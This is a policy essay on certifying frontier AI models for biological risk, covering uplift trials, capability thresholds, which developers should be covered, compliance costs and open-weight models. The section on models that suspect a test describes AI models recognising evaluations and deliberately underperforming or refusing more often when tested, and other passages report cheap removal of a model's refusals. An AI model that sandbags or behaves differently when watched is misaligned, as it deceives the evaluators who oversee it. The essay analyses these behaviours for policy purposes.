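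A strict limit requires a very large trial. If a model has no real effect, the success rate *p* is the same in both groups. Each group then needs roughly 10.5 × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people for a 90 per cent chance of passing, where *d* is the limit. If *p* is 6.6 per cent, each group needs about 520 people for a limit of five points and about 3,200 for a limit of two points. METR says the Hong trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per volunteer. At that rate, a trial with a two-point limit would cost about $80 million, although the real cost would probably be lower because many of the costs are fixed.

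The certifier could get more information from fewer people by counting the steps each volunteer completed, as Hong and colleagues did in their later analysis. It would then have to decide how much partial progress matters, because someone who gets halfway in eight weeks might finish in sixteen or never finish.

The trial is still evidence against the most alarming predictions. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it, and both were much too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 results make a fivefold effect from the models of that time improbable, but they don't rule out a twofold effect, which could also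 matter if many people tried.

An average can also understate how much AI would help a determined attacker, who might use it far better than a typical undergraduate and would not have to stop after eight weeks. But Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers a fully equipped laboratory and ready access to supplies, which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

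### Trials take longer than releases

The Hong trial still seems to be the most recent large laboratory test of this kind. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026, relies on it for evidence about laboratory work, although the volunteers had finished more than a year earlier. The models they used are now several generations old, so the trial is a poor basis for granting or refusing certification to a model released in late 2026.

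METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author of the trial, explains why it can't easily be repeated for each new model. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. METR thinks the shortage of people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

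METR therefore proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, with several models in each, to check whether quicker tests give the right answer. Developers would run the quick tests on every model. If a trial later showed that a model was more helpful than its quick-test scores had suggested, the company could strengthen its safeguards. METR accepts that this approach makes sense only when a few months of higher risk are tolerable and the release can be reversed, which rules out open-weight models.

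Regular trials would also help certifiers interpret test scores. If researchers found that a ten-point rise on a set of troubleshooting questions usually went with a two-point rise in laboratory success, a certifier could use the questions to estimate uplift. With only one large trial, certifiers can't make that conversion reliably, and it might change as people get better at using AI.

Trials with beginners also leave out some of the people who might benefit most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that a scientist from a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while a specialist would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured either effect. METR wants researchers to start designing trials for experts now, but teams of experts will be harder to recruit than undergraduates, and success will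 be harder to define when the work is original. Researchers would also have to make sure that the experiment itself did not produce dangerous knowledge.

### Why doing well on an easy test proves so little

Righetti argues in his essay that tests of dangerous capabilities are one-sided. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, because it lacks something an attacker would need, but one that does well might still be harmless, because an attacker would also need many other things. He published the essay on a blog edited by Ajeya Cotra, who had overseen a grant for the FutureHouse questions.

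For example, suppose that ten of 100 models could help someone make a biological weapon. All ten do well on an easy virology test, as do 45 of the 90 harmless models. Every model that does badly is therefore harmless, but only ten of the 55 that do well, or 18 per cent, are dangerous. A regulator that blocked all 55 would block 45 harmless models. If the other 45 harmless models improve over the next few years and also do well, the test will no longer provide any information, because every model will get the same result.

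This has happened to much of the testing in biology. METR says that developers could once use low scores on biology questions to help rule out danger, but models now outperform experts on most of these tests. Developers have responded by writing harder tests. In 2024, Righetti worried that models would eventually do well on every available test while officials still considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

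Righetti suggested a test hard enough that most people would accept the result. Researchers would give beginners $50,000 each and three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, in something like a garage laboratory. Half of them would have help from AI. All of them would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the skills themselves. This would be closer to an attack than the Hong trial, but also more expensive and harder to run safely. Righetti expects that people would still disagree about whether a 5 per cent success rate was frightening enough to justify drastic action.

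The reassuring half of his argument is conditional, because a low score is good evidence of safety only if the testers tried as hard to get a high one as an attacker would. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, points out that tests can prove that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly or didn't give it the right tools. Righetti gives an example from cybersecurity, where researchers at Google raised the score on one set of tasks from 2 to 71 per cent by switching to a newer model and giving it better tools.

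### How Anthropic decides that a model is dangerous

Developers have to make decisions about their models without waiting for conclusive evidence. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones, which might be more dangerous than any that exist today. Anthropic adds protections against misuse when a model has reached CB-1 or might have.

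In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It had done the same with Opus 5, which it judged to be below CB-2, and it gave its smaller model Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5. Like the decision on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, these decisions are largely precautionary, because nobody has run a large laboratory trial with any of these models. Certifiers could follow the same approach by assuming that any model with high scores on written tests is dangerous and then concentrating on its safeguards.

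The CB-2 decisions have become harder. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 put the model below CB-2, but described this as much less clear than earlier judgements. The company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion, with some uncertainty. In November, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

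A threshold's wording can matter as much as the evidence. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold once referred to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the wording that Anthropic adopted in 2026, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks more demanding, because a model could give a competent team a lot of help without replacing such specialists. The new definition may well be better. Still, a company that writes its own threshold can change it just as its models approach it, which is a good reason for a public body to write the threshold used in a certificate.

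That body would find it difficult to set a threshold. SecureBio points out that the danger in biology is likely to increase gradually as models help with more parts of the work, so there may be no obvious point at which to set one.

A certificate would also have to specify which version of a model it covered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos. The two should perform the same on a capability test but very differently on a refusal test. A certifier could reasonably approve Fable for the public and Mythos only for verified researchers.

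The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but doubted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Such a jump is a serious problem for any threshold, because the developer may not discover it until the model is finished and close to launch, when a laboratory trial would take far too long to settle the matter. Gradual improvement would let the developer see the threshold coming and prepare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concedes, in its chapter on models that pursue harmful aims of their own, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

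The best protection against a jump is to have safeguards ready before tests show they are needed. METR recommends this because filters for dangerous biology probably took months to build, and because using filters early lets a company reduce the number of harmless questions they block. A certificate could require tested safeguards once a model comes within a set distance of the threshold. Some developers would then pay for protections their models did not yet need, but the expense would be small compared with discovering the need after release.

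### Models that suspect a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way for a certifier as for everyone else. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an evaluation. Those tests examined the model's conduct rather than its knowledge of biology. Suspecting a test often gave the model an opportunity to behave differently, but the figure does not show that it did.

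A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that an earlier model could often tell tests from real use even when it did not say so. He agrees with the company that this was not yet distorting the results much, but predicts that later models will recognise tests better and mention it less often. If he is right, testers could not treat a model's silence as evidence that it believed the situation was real.

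The danger for a biology certificate is a model that does worse on purpose. A model can't fake the ability to solve a hard virology problem, so a high score remains good evidence of knowledge. But a model that recognised the test could give wrong answers and get a low score. Test awareness therefore weakens the half of Righetti's argument that a certifier would most like to rely on, that a low score is reassuring.

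Refusal tests have the opposite problem, because a model that suspects a test might refuse dangerous requests more often than it would with an ordinary user, making its safeguards look stronger than they are. This matters less for filters that run as separate programs and judge each message by its content, since they work the same way whether or not the model suspects a test. A certifier should therefore test the filters separately and give more credit for them than for the model's own refusals.

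Testers can make deception harder by basing their questions on real conversations, so that a test looks more like ordinary use. They can also train a copy of the model briefly on similar questions. If its score rises more than so little practice should allow, that would suggest the model had been holding back. A laboratory trial in which volunteers ask for help every day for eight weeks looks much more like ordinary use than a list of exam questions does. However, the models might still guess the trial's purpose from the volunteers' questions, particularly if many volunteers are working on the same tasks.

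None of these methods can prove that a model performed to its full ability. A certificate based on a low score should therefore state how the testers tried to raise the score and how often the model appeared to recognise the test. If the model appeared to recognise it in nearly every case, the certifier should disregard the low score and require the same safeguards as for a model that scored high.

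## Which developers must comply and what it costs them

Testing a model thoroughly can take months and cost millions of dollars, so a legislature can't demand it of everyone who trains one. It could decide who must comply based on the computing power used in training, the model's measured capability, the size of the company, or a list kept by an agency. Each criterion will sometimes burden the developer of a harmless model and sometimes miss a dangerous one.

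| Trigger | How it burdens a harmless model | How it misses a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Computing gets cheaper, so ordinary models eventually cross a fixed limit | A developer finds a more efficient method and stays below the limit |
| Measured capability | An easy test flags models that know some biology but couldn't help an attacker | Testers prompt the model badly, or it does worse on purpose |
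| Company size | A large company's weakest models count as well as its best | A small company trains something dangerous |
| Agency's list | Officials add a model out of excessive caution or hostility to its developer | Officials don't know that the model exists |

### How each trigger goes wrong

Compute is the most common trigger, but outsiders often don't know how much a developer used. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. None of the three came from Anthropic, although its Mythos model had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Mythos may have used less compute, or Epoch may have had no good figure for it. Either way, a regulator would need the developer's own records.

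A fixed limit also covers more models every year. In 2025 Iyngkaran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25. They also forecast that a moving limit, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would add only about 14 to 16 models a year. A moving limit keeps the regulator's workload steady, but a model that needed a certificate one year might not need one the next, even though it was just as dangerous.

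Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe how a dangerous model could stay below a limit on training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason through a question before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. Models like these also do better when they have more time to think, and a limit on training compute doesn't count the computing power they use while thinking.

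Even the developer may not have a single correct figure for how much computing power a model used. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the computing power used to run it might count. Two states could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether a model is covered.

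A trigger based on capability avoids these problems. But if a developer has no duties until it discovers that its model is dangerous, it has a reason not to test for danger. A regulator could run the tests itself, but it would have to test many harmless models too.

Letting an agency list the covered models is the most flexible option. The European Commission can place a model in its strictest tier even if training used fewer than 10^25 operations. California's legislators considered a weaker power for SB 53, which would have let the Attorney General ask them to cover smaller developers, but they dropped it. A secret list, such as one produced by the classified US process for naming covered models, is harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

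Companies named on a list may also sue to get off it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators list nonbank companies whose failure could endanger the economy. The council listed the insurer MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge overturned the decision, partly because the council had not considered what the listing would cost the company. In a dispute that long, most AI models would fall behind the frontier before the court ruled.

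### The limits in current laws and bills

Most current rules combine a compute limit with a financial one, which spares universities and small companies.

| Rule | Training compute | Company's finances |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on systemic risk | More than 10^25 | No limit |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
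| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, full duties | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year in revenue |
| Michigan's H.B. 4668, not yet law | No limit | More than $5 million spent on computing for the model, and more than $100 million for all models over 12 months |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 | No limit |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over three years |
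| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, over three years |

The FRONTIER Act's figures come from the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives and may change. Representative Trahan has since revised the bill, and Representative Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, according to Hashim and colleagues.

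Epoch estimates that a threshold of 10^25 would cover about six times as many models as one of 10^26. Anthropic's compute threshold is therefore much stricter than those in the state laws, though its financial test would exempt some of the additional developers. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. It also says a capability threshold may make sense later, if training a dangerous model starts to require less compute.

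Whether a developer must meet every threshold or only one can matter as much as where the thresholds are set. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sold anything and still not need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act. It would also avoid the yearly audit and the full duties under SB 53, because those depend on revenue too. Anthropic's test, which requires meeting only one threshold, would cover this company, and King recommends the same change to the federal bill.

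The July bill would let the Under Secretary raise the limits but not lower them. This protects small developers from an official who wants more power. But if a new method let companies train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, only Congress could lower the limit. King would let the Under Secretary move the compute limit in either direction, and would prefer to add a second trigger based on high scores in tests that the Commerce Department chooses.

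The June draft of the bill applied only to frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, whereas the state laws put some duties on every frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft's heavier duties began at $500 million in annual revenue.

Legislators can also tailor a rule too closely to a recent development. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that reportedly cost only about $6 million to train, though the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more. New York's legislators then added a clause on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, but the final law omits it. CSIS points out that such a clause would miss small, powerful models that other techniques could produce.

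### Regulating companies instead of models

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose deciding who must comply mainly by looking at the company rather than at each model. It makes sense to approve drugs individually because a drug's chemistry does not change after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise a whole bank because bad management can make its products dangerous overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models and the software around them.

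The sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. An estimated five to ten US companies are at the frontier. Legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and a spending threshold would need less frequent changes.

Regulating the company also covers dangers that no test of a single model would find. Thieves might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a powerful agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with a lot of it. Each might pass a biology test on its own, but the two could be dangerous together.

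A company might try to stay below the limit by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, combining the revenue and spending of affiliated companies.

Their approach has a more serious weakness, which they acknowledge. Models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons. They say they do not have "any very good answer" for regulating such models, but suggest a separate regime if only a few companies make them and heavy investment in public defences if many do. The approach is convincing for audits of security and safety procedures, which concern the whole company. It is much less convincing as the only trigger for a biology certificate,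 because a pathogen is equally dangerous whether a large or small company built the model that helped to make it.

### Four invented developers

The following developers are invented, and so are all their figures.

| Developer | Training compute | Yearly spending on AI | Yearly revenue | Could the model help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 4 × 10^26 | $12 billion | $20 billion | Yes |
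| Start-up that adapts another company's model for lawyers | 10^22, added to a model that took 2 × 10^26 | $8 million | $10 million | Yes, because the original model could |
| University group studying how models learn | 3 × 10^23 | $2 million | None | No |
| Small firm with an unusually efficient method | 6 × 10^24 | $40 million | $5 million | Yes |

| Rule | Large laboratory | Start-up | University group | Small firm |
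|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Covered | Depends on whether the original training counts | Exempt | Missed |
| High score on a biology test | Covered | Covered | Exempt, but only after taking the test | Covered, if someone tests the model |
| Spending above $1 billion a year | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Missed |
| Agency's list | Covered | Probably exempt | Exempt | Covered only if officials hear of it |
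| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Missed |
| SB 53, full duties | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Missed |
| EU duties on systemic risk | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered only if the Commission designates the model |

Every rule covers the large laboratory, so the choice of rule matters mainly for the other three developers. For the start-up, the outcome depends on how the rule defines compute. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. On one reading, this makes the start-up a frontier developer, which would have to publish a report on its model and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are clearer, someone who modifies a model normally takes on the same kind of duties as the original developer only if the modification used more than a third as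 much compute as the original training. The start-up used far less, so it would not normally take on those duties.

The capability test covers the start-up because of knowledge the original model already had. If the original developer has a certificate, repeating the whole examination would be wasteful. But the start-up may have weakened the safeguards while training the model to discuss crimes with lawyers. A sensible rule would let the start-up rely on the original certificate for capability and require it to retest only the safeguards.

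The small firm is the hardest case. A compute limit of 10^24 would cover it without covering the university group, but would also cover many harmless models. The rule could have two stages. Every model above the limit would take a quick automated test, and only those with high scores would need red-teaming and an outside evaluator. Official testers would have to run the first stage, because the small firm would have a reason to test its own model carelessly. The quick test would still have all the weaknesses of written questions, but it would let officials learn about the small firm's model before its release.

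### What compliance costs a developer

No government has yet put a frontier model through full certification for biological risk, so any estimate of the total cost is partly guesswork. In the best-known official estimate for AI rules, the European Commission expected in 2021 that its AI Act would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, such as a tool for sorting job applications. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of a frontier certificate, which would be much more complex and require biologists, red-teamers and people who can secure a model against theft.

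The costs of individual tests are better known, thanks to METR's estimates. Developers can share a written test once it exists, so staff would probably be the largest regular expense. If a developer needed 30 specialists at $1 million each, Thomas's benchmark for a good AI engineer, and spent another $20 million on outside evaluators and laboratory work, the total would be $50 million a year. The leading companies already run many of these tests, so much of this would not be new spending for them.

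Delay could cost far more. If a new model would bring in an extra $6 billion a year, a review that held up its release would postpone the following revenue:

- about $490 million for 30 days, the period Hassabis proposed for sharing a model before release;
- about $740 million for 45 days;
- about $1.5 billion for 90 days, the limit for a first review in the Romney group's bill.

These figures probably overstate the loss, because they are revenue rather than profit and some customers would buy later. A developer could also have the review done while it finished its own tests, so that a 30-day review delayed the launch by only a week or two. The harm would be greatest if a rival had already received approval, because customers might switch and not return.

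The closest thing to an experiment on the cost of a planned review is the 18 days in June 2026 when two Anthropic models were unavailable. But customers who suddenly lose a model they rely on are disrupted more than customers waiting for a new one, so even good figures from that episode would be an unreliable guide.

### What certification costs the government

CAISI has a budget of about $15 million. Third Way thinks this is too little to assess models reliably and systematically. It wants at least $100 million a year, as does the America First Policy Institute, and the June draft in the House calls for the same. Third Way has a reason to favour a larger agency, because it wants every frontier model vetted, but its judgement of the present budget seems right. At Thomas's figure, $15 million would pay for 15 engineers and leave nothing for computers, laboratories or secure offices.

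Kumar and Manning's moving limit would cover about 15 models a year. CAISI could then spend $1 million on each, about half the cost of the large laboratory trial. With $100 million, it could spend nearly $7 million on each.

If CAISI had too few staff, developers would wait longer. A team that needs 30 days per model can review 12 a year, and one that needs 45 days can review eight. For 15 models, CAISI would need at least two teams, and more if several companies finished models in the same month. A legal deadline wouldn't solve the problem. If a developer may release its model when the deadline passes, as OpenAI's blueprint would allow, an overworked agency will let some models through without a proper review. If the developer must keep waiting, its release is delayed because the government didn't hire enough people. Third Way concedes that agencies such as the FDA can take years to act.

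Congress could charge developers for reviews. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application with clinical data. Fifteen fees of that size would bring in about $65 million, more than four times CAISI's budget. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first application, and Congress could do the same for small AI developers.

### Whether certification protects large companies

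Lyons charges that licences protect established companies. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would answer that their bill avoids this by exempting smaller developers from the heavier duties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, describes requirements that depend on a developer's size. Nobody can yet test either claim on a certification regime for frontier models, but other industries provide some evidence.

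The European Union's data protection law applied to small companies as well as large ones. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that, a week after the law took effect in 2018, sites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained share. These overall changes had faded by the end of the year.

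Requiring approval before sale can also discourage small companies because the first product of its kind may take longer to approve. Ariel Dora Stern, who studies medical innovation, found that the first company to seek FDA approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device waited about seven months longer than the next company with a similar one. Small companies were less likely to go first. Regulators may likewise take longer over the first AI model with a new ability, and a small developer would have less money to last through the wait.

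Lyons's concern is therefore reasonable for a licence that applies to everyone. Exempting developers that spend less than $1 billion would remove most of the problem for start-ups, because they would have nothing to file, but it would do less for companies trying to catch up with the leaders. If compliance costs $50 million a year regardless of size, that is 0.4 per cent of the large laboratory's $12 billion in spending but 5 per cent for a company that has just reached $1 billion. The leaders would gain an advantage over their nearest challengers, probably the competitors they worry about most.

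The FRONTIER Act reduces this advantage by placing lighter requirements on companies in its middle tier. Shared tests and fees that rise with revenue would reduce it further. But exempting small companies would let the small firm in the example release its model, so a legislature that wants to protect both competition and public safety has good reason to make the first test quick and free.

### When a small company grows into coverage

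A company that crosses a size limit can suddenly face new duties, so some companies may try to stay just below it. In France, many labour law duties begin when a company has 50 employees, and economists have found an unusually large number of companies with 49. AI developers would find it harder to stop just below a limit, because holding down spending on computing could mean falling behind. They might still delay a purchase or report their spending differently.

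The FRONTIER Act would measure a developer's size on the first day of every month, using its revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. Suppose a start-up spends $100 million on AI in its first year, $300 million in its second and $700 million in its third, and earns $60 million over the three years. Once it has trained a model above the compute limit, it enters the middle tier. If the law has been in force for at least a year by then, the company has 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor.

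Ninety days should be enough for a company that tracked its spending and saw the limit coming, but meeting the deadline would be difficult for one that had never employed a biologist. A sudden merger could also bring a developer under the bill, which counts affiliated companies' finances.

The new framework would have to cover all the company's frontier models, including those it released while it was small. A certificate needs a similar rule, or the company could keep selling an untested model for years while its new ones went through review. The certifier could test the most capable existing model first and allow more time for the others. This would work for models on the company's own servers, but not for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

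## What a certificate at release does not reach

Suppose a certifier approves an open-weight model because it refuses dangerous biology questions. A week later, someone trains a copy to answer those questions and posts it under another name. The certificate still describes the original accurately, but anyone who wants help with a pathogen can download the copy. A certificate granted at release also does little about models from abroad, models a company keeps for its own staff, and certified models that later gain new abilities.

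### Open models and the price of removing safeguards

Open-weight models are especially useful to people without much money. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to a particular job and pay only for computing. The developer can't change or withdraw the model, so a scientist can repeat an experiment on the same model a year later. Some safety research is impossible without the weights, including some of the institute's own.

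The savings can be large. AISI compared costs on tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time. At advertised prices, these tasks cost $12.50 each with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek. A start-up with 10,000 such tasks a month would pay $125,000 with Claude or $2,800 with DeepSeek.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor every user, ban anyone or repair a safeguard that proves weak. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a congressional report on the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai. An estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. A certificate based on the 95 per cent rate would have relied on a safeguard that a small business could afford to remove.

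Testing capability with the safeguards off is therefore even more important for open models than for closed ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese ones. By the same reasoning, CAISI treated these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because users can also remove its refusals. The test checked whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

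A developer can also delay publishing the weights. After finishing GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Zhipu first spent two weeks evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

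The delay set a good precedent, but it didn't produce strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past them 64 to 100 per cent of the time using simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They published their results through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so the $4,400 figure is useful corroboration.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

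Removing a model's refusals cannot restore knowledge it never had. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text on dual-use biology (useful for both medicine and weapons) out of language models' training data. The filtered models kept their general abilities but did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. They still did badly after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training meant to teach them the missing material.

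That is the best evidence so far that an open model can have a lasting safeguard, though it has limits. The models had only about 7 billion parameters. They could also use dangerous information that a user gave them, so a filtered model might still explain a paper that an attacker had found. And 300 million tokens is very little compared with what it takes to train a language model from scratch, so a well-funded group could train on far more.

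A certificate could state how much retraining a model withstood. Safes have similar ratings, such as TL-30 for a safe that resisted 30 minutes of attack with common tools. A bank knows that such a safe can still be opened, and can decide whether 30 minutes is long enough for the police to arrive.

There is less evidence for biological design tools. Their developers have favoured filtering training data, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work had not established how well filtering survives retraining, or whether larger models resist retraining better. Researchers had improved some of the riskier abilities of Evo 2, a genome model, by training it on the viral data its developers had left out. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the protection remained.

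The same paper describes an alternative in which the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training and deletes those parameters before release. One training run then produces two models, one for trusted vaccine researchers and one for everyone else. This would avoid the main drawback of filtering, which is that it also takes the knowledge away from people who need it for good reasons.

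Both methods require a decision before or during training. If an open model fails certification at release, its developer can't cheaply go back and filter the training data, so the certifier would have to publish the standard at least one model generation ahead.

### Chinese models in American products

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and found that companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

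Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running each. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. Bot Mutiny also reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year. In the parts of the report read for Bot Mutiny, the committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

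How much this matters for a certificate depends partly on how far the Chinese models trail the best closed ones. CAISI and AISI have measured the gap, as has Barry for the research organisation Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4.

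| Open model | Ability | Lag behind comparable closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Overall | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The chairmen wrote that nobody could assume a safe six-month lead any longer in critical areas such as cybersecurity. They relied partly on an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which was five months old. Epoch's broader index puts GLM-5.3 slightly more than six months behind, so the chairmen's claim is fair for building complete attacks but doubtful for cyber ability as a whole.

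None of these figures is about biology, and AISI warns against applying its own to other abilities. The limited evidence suggests that the gap may be the wrong thing to measure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. According to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese account of the think tank's report, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a virology test where the human average was 22.6 per cent. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025. If a novice needs only a certain amount of help, a model that can provide it is a risk even when better models exist.

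### Whether import or purchasing rules could bind them

An import rule works best on products that are sold. In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the country and from sending updates to existing customers, so installed copies became steadily less useful. A downloaded AI model needs no updates from its developer. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer and had no contract with one, so officials had no sale to block.

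The government has more power over American businesses that use the models. The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Such a ban requires a way to find out what is inside a product, so *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", similar to a list of ingredients. Without such a list, a federal buyer of a tool like Composer 2 could break the rule unknowingly.

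The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison exaggerates how hard it is to switch models, at least for now. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. The chairmen argue more convincingly that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

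Congress could also require American businesses to use only certified models, whatever their origin. A foreign model could be tested without its developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 by downloading it and running it on its own servers. According to Huxiu, the CNAS report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release. That allows time for automated questions but not for careful red-teaming. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated about three weeks after the model came out.

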